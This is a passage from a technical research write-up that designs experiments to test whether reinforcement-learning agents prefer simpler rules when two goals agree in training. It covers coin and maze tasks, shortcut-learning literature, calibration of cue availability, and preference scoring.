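| Minimal network size, solution volume, local learning coefficient | Measure first | Measure first | Measure first |

The entries for rounds of computation assume that each operation combines two values. The pairs rule then needs three rounds, while nearly all of the matching tables need at least five. A preference for the pairs rule could therefore come from its fewer rounds as well as its shorter description. The measures in the last row depend on the network, so the designer must estimate them for the chosen architecture before training agents on the contest.

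**Other goals.** An agent might also learn a goal the designer did not intend to test. The percentages below show how often each such goal leads to the target in training, for the pairs rule and its matching table.

| Unlisted goal | Success in training | Level that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Always move right | 50% | The target is on the left |
| Take the shortest route to any object | 50% | The decoy is nearer |
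| Go to the object with more lights on | About 63% | The target has few lights on and the decoy has many |
| Keep going to the wall on the target's side | 100% | The agent can pass through the target |
| Check only the left object, and go right if it fails | 100% | Two targets, then two decoys |

Training discourages the first three, because they often lead to the decoy, but not the last two. The level with a passable target is modelled on the permeable end wall that Langosco and colleagues used in CoinRun. An agent that checks only the left object would go left on the level with two targets and right on the level with two decoys. The main test still works for such an agent, because it has to use one of the rules to judge the left object.

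### Why a fixed corner and a visible cheese cannot match

The coin task compares two tags in the same place. Maze I compares an object with a location, which is harder to make a fair comparison because convolutional networks process objects and locations differently.

A convolutional layer slides a small filter over its whole input. Its output at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = Σ K(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v) + b

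where x is the input, K(u, v) are the filter's weights, b is a constant, and the sum covers the few cells under the filter. The weights are the same everywhere. If the cheese moves by one cell, the layer's response also moves by one cell and otherwise stays the same, except near an edge. A filter that learned to detect cheese in the corner can therefore detect it anywhere. But away from the edges, the response to a piece of cheese does not depend on where in the maze it is.

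Information about absolute position enters in two other ways. First, at the edge of the image, the filter extends beyond the last pixel, and the layer usually fills the gap with zeros. Cells near the edge therefore respond differently, and each further layer of 3-by-3 filters can carry this difference one cell inward. Second, these agents' networks have a dense layer after the convolutional ones, with a separate weight for each position in the final grid, so it can respond differently to cheese on the left and cheese on the right.

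The corner in Maze I is in the same place on every level, so the network can store its position in the weights, but the network has to find the cheese in each new image. The corner's position is a constant function of the level, so its average sensitivity is zero. A larger or brighter cheese would be easier to find, but its position would still vary between levels. To give the location goal any complexity, the designer has to let the location vary and include something on the level that indicates it.

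Keeping the cheese in the corner throughout training causes another problem. The dense layer never receives a response to cheese from anywhere else, so its weights for cheese in other places get no useful training, just as the weights for cheese in cells 1 to 3 never moved in the four-cell maze. If the agent then ignores cheese in the middle of the maze, the reason may be that it never learned to act on cheese there, not that it prefers the corner.

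*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* gives some evidence for this. It compares Langosco and colleagues' networks for cheese regions of different sizes. The networks for the two smallest regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2, did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5-by-5 region, while networks for larger regions sometimes did. There was only one network for each size, so part of the difference could be due to the seed.

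Most of the study concerns the network for the 5-by-5 region. The researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner separated at some point, which they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Always predicting "cheese" would therefore be right 71.4% of the time, and a statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time:

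- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

The agent was less likely to go to the cheese when these distances were large. Leaving out the distance to the corner lowered the accuracy most, to 75.9%. Yet an agent that wanted the cheese as soon as possible would consider only the number of steps, because it can't walk through walls. The distances are strongly correlated, and the researchers are more confident about the effect of the number of steps than that of the straight-line distance from the decision square. Still, how strongly the cheese attracts the agent seems to depend on where the cheese is, so this agent's two goals are not fully separate.

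The network's internal activity is consistent with this account. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. By raising a single one of the layer's 32,768 values, the researchers could often send the agent to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less reliably for places further from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect than changing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

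The researchers also replaced the values in the 11 channels with those from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's absolute position. Later layers can make the network more likely to move toward cheese in some positions than in others, even though it detects cheese in all of them.

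Procgen's mazes also vary in size, with padding around the smaller ones, so the corner of the maze is not always near the corner of the image. The network for the 5-by-5 region sometimes stopped short of the corner, and opening a path to the extreme top right made it more likely to go there. So "the corner" was not a single, well-defined goal either. A room of fixed size avoids this ambiguity.

### The maze task with signs and tags

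The proposed maze still has a location goal and an identity goal as rivals, but the designer can choose how complex each goal's rule is. The location goal is "reach the object in the half of the room that the signs indicate". The identity goal is "reach the object whose tag satisfies the tag rule". Signs and tags both have eight lights.

1. Make a room of 11 by 11 cells surrounded by a wall. Turn each cell in the five left-hand columns into a wall with a probability of 25%, copy the result to the right half as a mirror image, and leave the middle column free.
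2. Put two objects on free cells that mirror each other, and two signposts on another such pair.
3. In training, start the agent in any remaining free cell. In the test, start it in the middle column.
4. Choose the target at random. Give it a tag that satisfies the tag rule, and give the decoy a tag that fails it.
5. Draw a separate pattern for each signpost, so that both indicate the target's half. Patterns that satisfy the sign rule indicate the right half, and all others indicate the left.
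6. Discard the level if the agent can't reach each object without touching the other.

The agent moves up, down, left or right and can walk over signposts. As in the coin task, touching either object ends the episode, and only the target earns a reward. The input is 20 Boolean grids, one each for the walls, the agent, the objects, the signposts and the 16 kinds of light. There are two signposts to match the two tags, so each goal's information is in two cells, and reading either cell correctly is enough to find the target.

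The mirrored walls make the paths to the two objects equally long in the test, because every route from the middle column to the left object has a mirror image that leads to the right object. Mazes from Procgen's generator don't ensure equal path lengths. They have only one route between any two cells, so one object can block the way to the other.

Varying the starting cell in training separates location from direction. If the agent always started in the middle, "go to the object in the left half" and "go left" would be almost the same goal. But an agent that starts near the left wall may have to move right to reach that object.

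On the main test levels, the object that satisfies the tag rule is in the half that the signs do not indicate. Two checks, like those in the coin task, test the agent's use of signs and tags separately. On one, both objects satisfy the tag rule, so only the signs can guide the agent. On the other, the two signposts indicate opposite halves, so only the tags can. An agent that chooses consistently on both checks has learned to use both kinds of information.

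### Signs against signs and tags against tags

The network has to process signs and tags differently, even when their rules are equally complex. A convolutional layer can apply the tag rule at every object with the same weights, and the answer "yes" appears in the cell that the agent should reach. The answer to the sign rule appears at a signpost, so the network has to carry it across the room and combine it with information about which half each object is in. That information comes only from the edges or the dense layer. This may give tags an advantage, but its size is hard to predict.

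The designer should therefore begin with contests in which both goals use the same kind of information. In a contest between signs, the objects carry no tags, and each signpost shows two signs with different rules. In a contest between tags, there are no signposts, and each object carries two tags, as in the coin task. The rival goals in each contest depend on absolute position in the same way, so any preference must come from the rules. The designer can then test signs against tags, using all four combinations of short and long rules.

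In the next table, "short" means the pairs rule and "long" means its matching table. The last column shows what would happen if agents favoured tags regardless of the rules.

| Contest | Description length | Average sensitivity, Fourier degree | General preference for tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sign or long sign | Short sign | Even split | Even split |
| Short tag or long tag | Short tag | Even split | Even split |
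| Short sign or short tag | Tag, by a few bits | Even split | Tag |
| Long sign or long tag | Tag, by a few bits | Even split | Tag |
| Short sign or long tag | Sign | Even split | Tag |
| Long sign or short tag | Tag | Even split | Tag |

These predictions apply sensitivity and degree only to the light rules. The location goal is slightly longer than the identity goal because its description has to include the halves of the room, but this difference is small compared with the difference of about 180 bits between the rules. The number of rounds of computation again gives roughly the same predictions as description length. Minimal network size, solution volume and the local learning coefficient need separate estimates for signs and tags.

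A single mixed contest could be misleading. Suppose 80% of agents follow the tag when both rules are equally long (odds of 4 to 1), and 70% follow the shorter rule when both rules are of the same kind (odds of 7 to 3). If the two tendencies act independently, their odds multiply. About 90% of agents would then follow a short tag over a long sign, and about 63% would follow a long tag over a short sign. A researcher who ran only the second contest would wrongly conclude that agents prefer longer rules.

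The contests of the same kind also help test the assumption of independence. They measure the preference for the shorter rule for signs and for tags, and the mixed contests show whether multiplying the odds predicts the results. If it does not, the effect of complexity depends on the kind of goal, and a single figure for "the simplicity bias" would be misleading.

Several other goals could still explain an agent's behaviour in the maze:

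| Unlisted goal | Level that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Walk to a certain wall or corner | The room contains no objects |
| Move in the direction that the signs indicate | The agent starts to the left of both objects, and the signs indicate the left half |
| Take the shortest route to any object | The agent starts near the decoy |
| Go to the object that is closest in a straight line | The decoy is just behind a wall, and the target is a shorter walk away |
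| Read only the left signpost | The signposts indicate opposite halves, in both arrangements |
| Go right if either of two rival signs indicates right | The signs conflict, in both directions |

The last row applies to levels that set one sign against another. If the designer tested only levels where the short sign points right and the long sign points left, an agent that goes right whenever either sign points right would seem to follow the short one. If the signs were reversed, it would seem to follow the long one. The designer therefore has to include every conflict in both directions equally often.

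An agent may also follow the tag in some parts of the room and the signs in others. To check for this, the designer can adapt a method from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who kept the walls and the agent's starting cell fixed, moved the cheese through 122 positions and recorded the agent's return for each. The resulting maps showed blind spots, where an agent that otherwise did well often failed to get the cheese. In the proposed maze, the designer would move the mirrored pair of objects through all the free cells and record which object the agent chooses each time.

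## Matching visibility, reward density and ease of learning

The two tags in the rebuilt coin task share a cell, have the same number of input grids and always lead to the same reward in training. An agent may still learn one tag's rule faster than the other's, and it might follow that rule because it learned it first, regardless of the rule's length. In the maze task, signs and tags also appear in different places. To attribute a preference to complexity, a designer has to know how much such differences alone can affect which goal an agent follows.

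### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) used an artificial classification task to vary a cue's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) independently of its availability (how easily a network can extract it).

Each example starts from a class y (−1 or +1) and two hidden numbers, z₁ and z₂. The numbers follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means of yμ₁ and yμ₂, so the sign of each number usually matches the class. A cue's predictivity is the probability of a match, which is 90% if μ is 1.28 and 85% if μ is 1.04. The first cue is the shortcut, which is easier to extract, and the second is the core cue, which predicts at least as well.

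The program then hides both numbers in a list of 100 inputs. It multiplies each number by an amplification factor α and a random direction w in the input space, and adds the results:

x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂

The first form of availability is amplification, which covers both making a signal stronger and repeating it. The second is nesting, in which the program can pass a cue's part of the sum through a random network with η layers before the addition. This distorts the signal but keeps the order of its values. With more layers, a classifier has to do more work to recover the cue.

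To measure which cue a trained network uses, the researchers test it on 900 points spaced evenly over the values of both cues:

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ d · sign(z₁)| − |Σ d · sign(z₂)| )

n is the number of points and d is the network's decision (0 or 1). A network that uses only the shortcut scores 1, one that uses only the core cue scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0. Even the best possible classifier may partly use the shortcut, so the researchers subtract its score from the network's and call the difference the shortcut bias.

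Eight-layer networks trained on 3,200 examples preferred the more available cue when both cues were right 90% of the time. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they preferred it even when it predicted less well. The bias grew with the number of layers. A theoretical analysis of very wide two-layer ReLU networks also predicts a bias toward the more available cue, because these networks are more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of α and μ. By that formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time overtakes a core cue that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut's amplification is about 1.24 times as large. The formula rests on several approximations and does not give the size of the preference.

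Linear networks showed little bias, but this exception does not apply to rival goals. When both cues are right 90% of the time, they disagree on about 12% of the training examples, and those examples determine how much weight each cue should get. Rival goals never disagree in training, so there are no such examples. Suppose a linear network starts with zero weights and one of two perfect cues is twice as strong as the other. Training then gives the stronger cue four times as much influence on the output, so the network follows it whenever the cues conflict.

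Hermann and colleagues also tested nesting, with both cues amplified equally and only three runs per setting, and found that the networks preferred the cue with less nesting. In pictures where the colours of a circle and a square carried the two cues, a convolutional network relied more on the circle as the circle grew from one to five times its original size. At four times, the bias towards the circle persisted even when its colour was the less predictive cue. The cheese in Maze I covered only a few pixels, which put it at a similar disadvantage compared with the maze's edges.

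### Learning speed and early reliability

Cues of equal size can differ in how easy they are to learn. Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, made black-and-white images of 30 by 30 pixels with two cues, each of exactly 27 pixels. One was a scatter of pixels, spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corners. The other was a set of three symbols, each a "+" or an "x", and the number of each indicated the class. Networks trained on one cue alone took an average of 95 epochs, or passes through the training images, to learn the scatter and 849 to learn the symbols. Training lasted at most 1,000 epochs, so the second figure may be too low.

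The next table gives the average accuracy over five runs for networks with 100 units per hidden layer. Guessing gives 33.3%.

| Training images | Scatter only, 1 layer | Symbols only, 1 layer | Scatter only, 10 layers | Symbols only, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter only | 99.3% | 33.5% | 98.7% | 33.7% |
| Symbols only | 38.7% | 100% | 37.5% | 99.0% |
| Both cues | 96.2% | 33.3% | 95.9% | 33.2% |
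| Both, with 23% wrong scatters | 77.4% | 85.0% | 93.4% | 33.0% |

When the images contained both cues, the networks learned the scatter and ignored the symbols. When the scatter was wrong in 23% of the images, the networks with one hidden layer began to use the symbols, but those with ten layers did not, even though the symbols were always right and these networks could learn them when they were the only cue. This fits the finding that depth increases a network's bias toward the more available cue.

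How well a cue predicts the class can also change during training. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) added textures to images and varied the probability p that the texture matched the object's class. They then tested the networks on conflict images, where object and texture indicated different classes. In the first two experiments below, p applied to an early stage of training. In the other two, they kept a network's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

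| Experiment | Texture unreliable | Chose object / texture | Texture reliable | Chose object / texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes, small convolutional network | Random at first | 81% / 10% | Throughout | 6% / 88% |
| Digits, small convolutional network | p = 0.25 | 63% / 14% | p = 1 | 3% / 90% |
| Digits, ten fixed networks | p = 0.10 | 59% / 5% | p = 1 | 0.5% / 98% |
| Photographs, seven fixed networks | p = 0.10 | 57% / 5% | p = 1 | 11% / 86% |

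At p = 1, texture and object predict the class equally well, as rival goals do. The researchers also varied how strongly the texture showed in the photographs. At p = 1, raising its strength from 0.15 to 0.50 increased the share of texture choices from 60% to 90%, so availability alone shifted the choice between two perfect cues.

The benefit of an unreliable texture did not last. Networks trained from scratch on photographs with p = 0.10 chose the texture in 7% of conflicts. After one more epoch on images with highly predictive textures, they chose it in 83% of conflicts, and after 48 epochs in all of them. A designer who trains agents in stages, for example by starting with easy levels, should therefore ensure that both rules hold at every stage. Training agents on the harder rule first is also an unreliable way to offset its difficulty, because later training may erase the advantage.

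### A calibration procedure

To find out whether two goals are equally easy to learn, the designer trains agents on each goal alone. In the coin task, one tag indicates the target as usual while the other shows random patterns on both objects, so the input keeps its size but the idle tag carries no information. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) notes that a misleading feature may harm one model but not another, so the network, training method and number of steps should be the same as in the contest. Twenty or more seeds per goal would show how much the learning curves vary by chance.

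**Comparing whole curves.** A single figure such as the number of steps to 95% success can mislead. Suppose agents trained on two goals fail at the following rates:

| Million episodes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A | 50% | 20% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 5% |
| Goal B | 50% | 48% | 45% | 30% | 5% | 5% |

If the two goals competed, an agent would probably learn A, even though B reaches a failure rate of 5% first, because the agent would already be choosing well by A's rule in the second million episodes. The area between the failure curve and a fixed floor reflects this better than the time taken to reach 5%. With the floor at 5%, the area is 680,000 extra failures for A and 1,530,000 for B. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) defines a similar area for prediction errors, the surplus description length,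 and warns that it is only a lower bound if training ends before the learner reaches the floor.

If the agent learns one goal more slowly, the designer makes that goal's cue more visible or the other cue less visible. In a game with images, the designer can change the size of the objects or their contrast with the background. In Boolean grids, the designer can repeat a tag's grids or represent a lit light by a number other than 1. Under plain gradient descent, using n copies of a grid has the same average effect as multiplying the values of a single copy by √n, provided all the initial weights come from the same normal distribution. The six dish grids in Cheese on a Dish would then be equivalent to a single grid with values about 2.4 times as large. This equivalence doesn't hold for optimizers that rescale each weight's update, such as Adam, so the designer has to find the right setting by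 trial.

Some learning curves will not match at any setting, for example if agents learn the table gradually and the pairs rule in one late jump. The designer can then run the contest at two settings, one where agents learn the pairs rule slightly faster than the table and one where they learn it slightly slower. If agents prefer the same rule at both settings, the difference in speed cannot be the reason.

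In the contest, a stronger signal may also attract an agent more than the signal's learning curve suggests. The designer can measure this by giving both tags the same rule, making one tag brighter, and recording how much each increase in brightness changes agents' preference. The designer can then express a preference for the short rule as the extra brightness that the long rule's tag needs before agents split evenly between the two.

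**Swapping sprites.** A sprite is the picture that represents an object in a game. In half of the runs, sprite 1 should represent the short rule and sprite 2 the long one, and in the other half the reverse. Any brightness setting from the calibration should stay with its rule when the sprites are swapped. Suppose 80% of agents follow the short rule when it is on sprite 1 (odds of 4 to 1) and 60% when it is on sprite 2 (odds of 1.5 to 1). If the two effects multiply, the short rule contributes odds of √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4 to 1, which corresponds to 71% of agents. The remaining factor of about 1.6 comes from the sprite. Without the swap, a colour-channel effect like the one in Maze II could be mistaken for a preference for short rules.

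In the contest, both rules lead the agent to the same object, so it earns the reward at the same step whichever rule it follows. The separate calibration runs need to match each other in distances, obstacles and an untrained agent's chance of success, which is about 50% in the coin task. The test levels already place both objects at the same distance.

The rival rules should also accept inputs equally often. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of the same input. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less of the activity in the last hidden layer than equally difficult features present in 50%. The coin task meets this condition because the pairs rule and its matching table both accept 120 of the 256 patterns, and each level shows one accepted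 and one rejected pattern per tag.

In the maze task, the designer can first give signs and tags the same rule and strengthen the signs until agents follow each equally often. Tests of short rules against long ones then start from this setting.

### Is ease of learning a confound or a mechanism?

Matching the learning curves could remove the effect the experiment is meant to find. Networks may prefer simple rules because they learn them sooner, in which case ease of learning would be a mediator, a step in the chain from simplicity to preference. If ease of learning instead depends on unrelated things such as brightness, it is a confounder, and a fair test must remove its influence.

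If an agent learns one rule slightly sooner than another, this small lead can grow into a strong preference. Suppose an agent in the coin task picks the right object with probability q. Averaged over many episodes, the training update to its choice is proportional to q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for an agent that guesses and about 0.01 for one that is right 99% of the time. Once one rule brings the agent to 99%, training therefore pushes it towards the other rule about 25 times more weakly than when it was guessing, even though that rule would earn just as much reward.

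Some theorists define complexity through the learning curve itself. In prequential coding, a learner predicts each label before seeing it, pays a number of bits that depends on how improbable it considered the right answer, and then trains on that example:

L = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier examples)

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that researchers can compute this total from training logs, and that it depends on the training algorithm. According to *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024), the part of the area that lies above the curve's final level estimates the description length of the trained model, so fast learning implies a simple model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* uses the same method to measure the complexity of each feature. A designer who matches the prediction curves of two rules therefore also matches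 the rules on this measure, even though one takes 7 bits in a language of formulas and the other almost 190.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) shows that for a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, the sum of the prediction errors during training equals the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigned to the data in advance. A model that needs few examples to predict well thus has a higher marginal likelihood. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cautions that this relationship does not hold for the number of training steps. A model that takes more steps to converge can have the higher marginal likelihood if its first predictions were better, much as goal A had fewer failures than goal B but converged later.

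In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a target feature and negative text if it did not. In one condition, a rival feature appeared in exactly the same training prompts as the target feature. To measure how easy each feature was to extract, they trained a classifier to detect it in the original model and computed the description length from how quickly the classifier learned. The easier the target feature was to extract relative to its rival, the more reward the model earned on test prompts that contained only one of them.

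When the researchers added training prompts that contained only the second feature, tasks with harder target features needed more of these prompts. Three tasks, from easiest to hardest, needed shares of 1%, 5% and 50% to reach high reward on such prompts. This is the closest reinforcement-learning evidence to the proposed contest, but its measure combines simplicity and ease of learning. The researchers also left out runs in which training had failed on prompts with neither feature. Wolnitza and Dellen go further and define a cue's complexity as the number of iterations a network needs to learn it, which makes it impossible to separate simplicity from speed of learning as the cause of a preference.

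A cue's brightness, size and repetition affect how quickly a network learns it but don't change the rule. The experiments with stronger textures in photographs and with extra dish grids both show that such changes can alter which rule the network learns. An experiment that ignores them could attribute an effect of the display to the rule's short description.

Learning order may not be the whole explanation either. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report an easy feature, the state of one input, and a hard one, the parity of four others. The easy feature explained far more of the activity in the last hidden layer, even when the networks reported both perfectly. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It disappeared when they also counted activity that tracked any combination of the four inputs, so part of the gap reflects the many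 ways a network can represent the hard feature. In some image networks with connections that skip layers, shape was the slowest feature to learn but the most strongly represented. These networks had to report every feature, so the experiments did not test which of two rival cues a network follows.

Simple rules could also have an advantage because more weight settings implement them (a larger solution volume). Scimeca and colleagues connected a network that relied on colour to one that relied on orientation by a path of weight settings. Every setting on the path classified the training pictures correctly, but most relied on colour, and the change to orientation came only near the end. If simple rules win because of their solution volume, matching the learning curves may not remove this advantage.

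The designer does not have to choose between matched and unmatched contests in advance, because running both answers two different causal questions. In the unmatched version, both tags are equally bright and appear in the same number of grids, but agents may learn one rule faster than the other. This version tests whether agents follow a rule more often when a short rule replaces a long one and nothing else changes. The result includes every way length might affect the outcome, including through learning speed. In the matched version, the designer adjusts brightness to offset the difference in speed, to test whether the short rule would still win if agents learned both equally fast.

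A third version, with equal rules and unequal brightness, tests whether faster learning can change the agent's choice at all. Without it, a preference that disappeared after matching could have come from something other than faster learning, such as the brighter lights attracting the agent directly.

| Unmatched version | Matched version | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | Even split | Short rules win because agents learn them faster |
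| Short rule | Short rule | Length, or a property tied to it such as network size, has an effect beyond speed |
| Even split | Short rule | The short rule was slower to learn, which hid another advantage |
| Long rule | Even split | Agents learn the long rule faster and follow it for that reason |
| Even split | Even split | Length has no effect large enough to detect with this pair |

The unmatched version is more useful for predicting which goal an agent will learn, because ordinary training does not equalize learning speeds. It is also more fragile, because its result depends on what counts as an equal display, which is clear for two panels of eight lights but not for a coin and the end of a level. The matched version helps explain a preference, but an even split would not show that simplicity has no effect on which goal an agent learns in ordinary training.

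### Nesting, where the two cannot be separated

Amplification and nesting affect complexity differently, although Hermann and colleagues treat both as availability. Making a cue brighter changes the solution volume, but not the program, the rounds of computation or the number of parameters needed. For example, a network with no hidden layers or bias term might have two inputs that are perfect cues, coded as +1 or −1. If the cues are equally strong, half of the random weight settings that are right in training follow each cue when the two conflict. If one cue is three times as strong, about 80% follow it.

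Nesting changes nearly every measure at once. To recover a cue that has passed through several layers of a random network, a classifier has to undo those layers. The rule, stated in terms of the raw input, then usually has a longer description and needs more rounds of computation and a larger network. "The cue is hard to extract" and "the rule is complex" describe the same computation here, so no experiment can distinguish them.

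The light rules show how general the problem is. A designer could define a hidden ninth light that is on whenever the other eight satisfy the pairs rule. The goal "reach the object whose tag satisfies the pairs rule" is then the same as "reach the object whose ninth light is on", which is a trivial rule applied to a nested cue. The matching table also becomes a trivial rule, applied to a different nested cue. Displaying each tag's ninth light would make both cues equally available, but it would also remove the difference in complexity.

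The designer therefore has to set the boundary between cue and rule before the experiment. One workable convention is to treat the individual lights as the cues and everything computed from them as part of the rule. Brightness, size and number of copies then count as availability, and the designer can match them without changing the rule. A difference in how hard the lights are to combine counts as complexity, and only matching the learning curves would remove its effect on learning speed.

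## Running the experiment and measuring which goal was adopted

Each training run produces one agent, and the designer has to infer which rule it follows from its behaviour on new levels. An agent that picks objects at random and one that gives both rules equal weight can both split their choices evenly, so the designer should test an agent's capabilities before measuring which rule it prefers.

### Skill first, then choices

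Abdel Sadek and colleagues made two checks before they called a failure goal misgeneralization. They measured the agents' return on levels where the rival goals agree, to confirm that the agents could do the task. On distinguishing levels, they calculated the proxy return, which is what an agent would have earned if the proxy goal had been rewarded. A low ordinary return with a high proxy return shows that the agent kept its skills but pursued the proxy.

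In the coin task with two tags, the designer can calculate a return for each rule. A skilled agent should, for example, reach the target on at least 95% of 1,000 new levels where the rules agree. On the main test levels, the agent can touch the object that satisfies the pairs rule, touch the one that satisfies the matching table, or run out of time. Many time-outs indicate a loss of skill.

Leaving out unskilled agents can make one rule look preferred when neither is. Suppose 200 seeds split evenly between the rules, but 30 of the 100 agents that lean towards the table never reach 95% because the table is harder to learn. Of the remaining 170 agents, 59% follow the pairs rule. The designer should therefore report every failure and, if possible, train all the agents for longer until nearly all reach 95%.

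Accidental touches need a correction too. In the coin task the objects are on opposite sides of the agent, so it can't touch one on the way to the other. In the maze task it can, and the designer can measure how often by making one object invisible, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did. If an agent heads for object A on a share s of the levels and touches the wrong object by accident at a rate t, then

observed share for A = s(1 − t) + (1 − s)t

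At the accident rate of about 20%, an observed share of 65% means that the agent headed for A on 75% of the levels. This calculation assumes that accidents are equally common in both directions.

The designer should report each agent's share separately, because an average of 50% across 100 agents could mean that 50 consistently follow one rule and 50 the other, or that no agent has a preference.

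### Measuring the critic

These tests measure only the actor. The critic may have learned a different rule, as results with the permeable wall in CoinRun suggested. Brown and Young scored only their agents' choices, although their actor and critic shared every layer except the last.

In the coin task, learning either rule may barely improve the critic's predictions. A skilled agent almost always reaches the target, so its return depends only on the target's distance. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, as in the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the return is 0.996 for a target 5 cells away and 0.992 for one 9 cells away, so a critic that ignored the tags would make only tiny errors. With a factor of 0.9, the returns are 0.66 and 0.43, so the critic has to identify the target to predict the return accurately.

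The designer can then test the critic on block-free levels where the two rules conflict. On the first level, the pairs rule's object is 5 cells away and the table's object is 9 cells away. On the second, the distances are swapped. A critic that follows the pairs rule should estimate 0.66 on the first level and 0.43 on the second, and a critic that follows the table should estimate 0.43 and 0.66. Subtracting the second estimate from the first and dividing by 0.23 gives a score of about +1 for a critic that follows the pairs rule and about −1 for one that follows the table.

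Here, unlike in CoinRun, the actor and the critic both have to identify the target, so if they followed different rules, the difference between their tasks would be a less plausible explanation.

### Scoring many preferences at once

Brown and Young (May 2026) made the most extensive measurements of goal preferences so far. Their agents saw 8 by 8 mazes as colour images and received a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a certain colour and shape, and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goal objects. Of the 298 agents, 12 learned one goal each, 96 learned a second goal after the first, and 190 trained with distractors, which were objects that earned no reward.

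The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal. They ran 100 episodes per pair and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V(A) − V(B))/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. "Neither object" is also one of the options compared, with its score fixed at zero, so the agent usually leaves alone any object with a negative score.

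The researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and tested them on the rest, leaving out pairs where the two shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the tested pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shape outweighed colour on average, but individual features varied widely in strength. The researchers fitted a model that estimates how strongly each feature drives a trained agent's choices. The cross had a strength of 8.9, the ring and the plus sign 6.1 each, blue 4.8, red 4.5, the diamond 3.5 and black 1.6. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Black was probably weak because the maze walls were also black.

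Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds highly. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and limited learning of the new one, so an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on a red cross. In the coin task, every agent should therefore start from new random weights, because an agent that had already learned one rule alone in a calibration run would still be influenced by that training when the two rules competed.

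The model predicts preferences from an agent's training history alone. It computes each object's value as a weighted sum of its features and simulates how training would change the weights. Its average prediction error was 0.151 (lower is better, and guessing scores 0.368). The error rose to 0.204 when the model ignored the first stage and to 0.153 when it ignored only the order of the stages, so the content of an agent's training mattered more overall than its order.

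The researchers also fitted scores directly to each agent's choices. The error was 0.092 when each object had its own score and 0.125 when scores had to be sums of features. The additive assumption is therefore useful but not exactly right.

The main limitation is that Brown and Young trained only one seed for each combination of goals. They argue that the many related combinations serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. These combinations help with averages over many agents, but a result for one combination, such as the red diamond, could be due to its seed. They also used only one network design and training method.

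Nobody has related these feature strengths to complexity. Since the data are public, a researcher could measure the minimal network size for each colour and shape and check whether the stronger features need smaller networks. Only seven features were ever training goals, so the result would be suggestive at best.

### From scores to complexity weights

The scoring system can be extended to rules. Instead of fitting a free score to each rule, the designer assumes that the score depends on the rule's complexity. For agents trained on rival rules A and B,

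log(P(A) / P(B)) = Σ βₖ · (Cₖ(B) − Cₖ(A)) + controls

Here P(A) is the share of agents that follow rule A, and Cₖ(A) is the complexity of rule A on measure k. A positive weight βₖ means agents favour the rule that is simpler on measure k when the two rules are equal on the other measures. The controls cover brightness, the sprite and the share of patterns that each rule accepts.

Brown and Young could compare many objects within one agent. In the coin task, each agent learns about only two rules, so the comparison is across agents and the scores describe the training procedure.

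A hypothetical set of results shows how to calculate the weights:

| Contest | Share following the first rule | Log-odds | Extra bits in the table | Other difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs rule or matching table | 70% | 0.85 | about 180 | None in sensitivity or degree |
| Eight-light parity or balanced table | 40% | −0.41 | 244 | Parity's sensitivity is higher by 4 |
| Four-light parity or table of equal sensitivity | 80% | 1.39 | 239 | Parity's degree is lower by 4 |

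The first contest gives a weight of 0.47 per 100 bits of description length. At that weight, length alone would give log-odds of 1.15 for eight-light parity, but the observed log-odds are −0.41. If average sensitivity explains the gap of about 1.55, its weight is 0.39 per unit. In the third contest, length alone would give log-odds of 1.12, and the observed log-odds are 1.39, which leaves a weight of 0.07 per degree.

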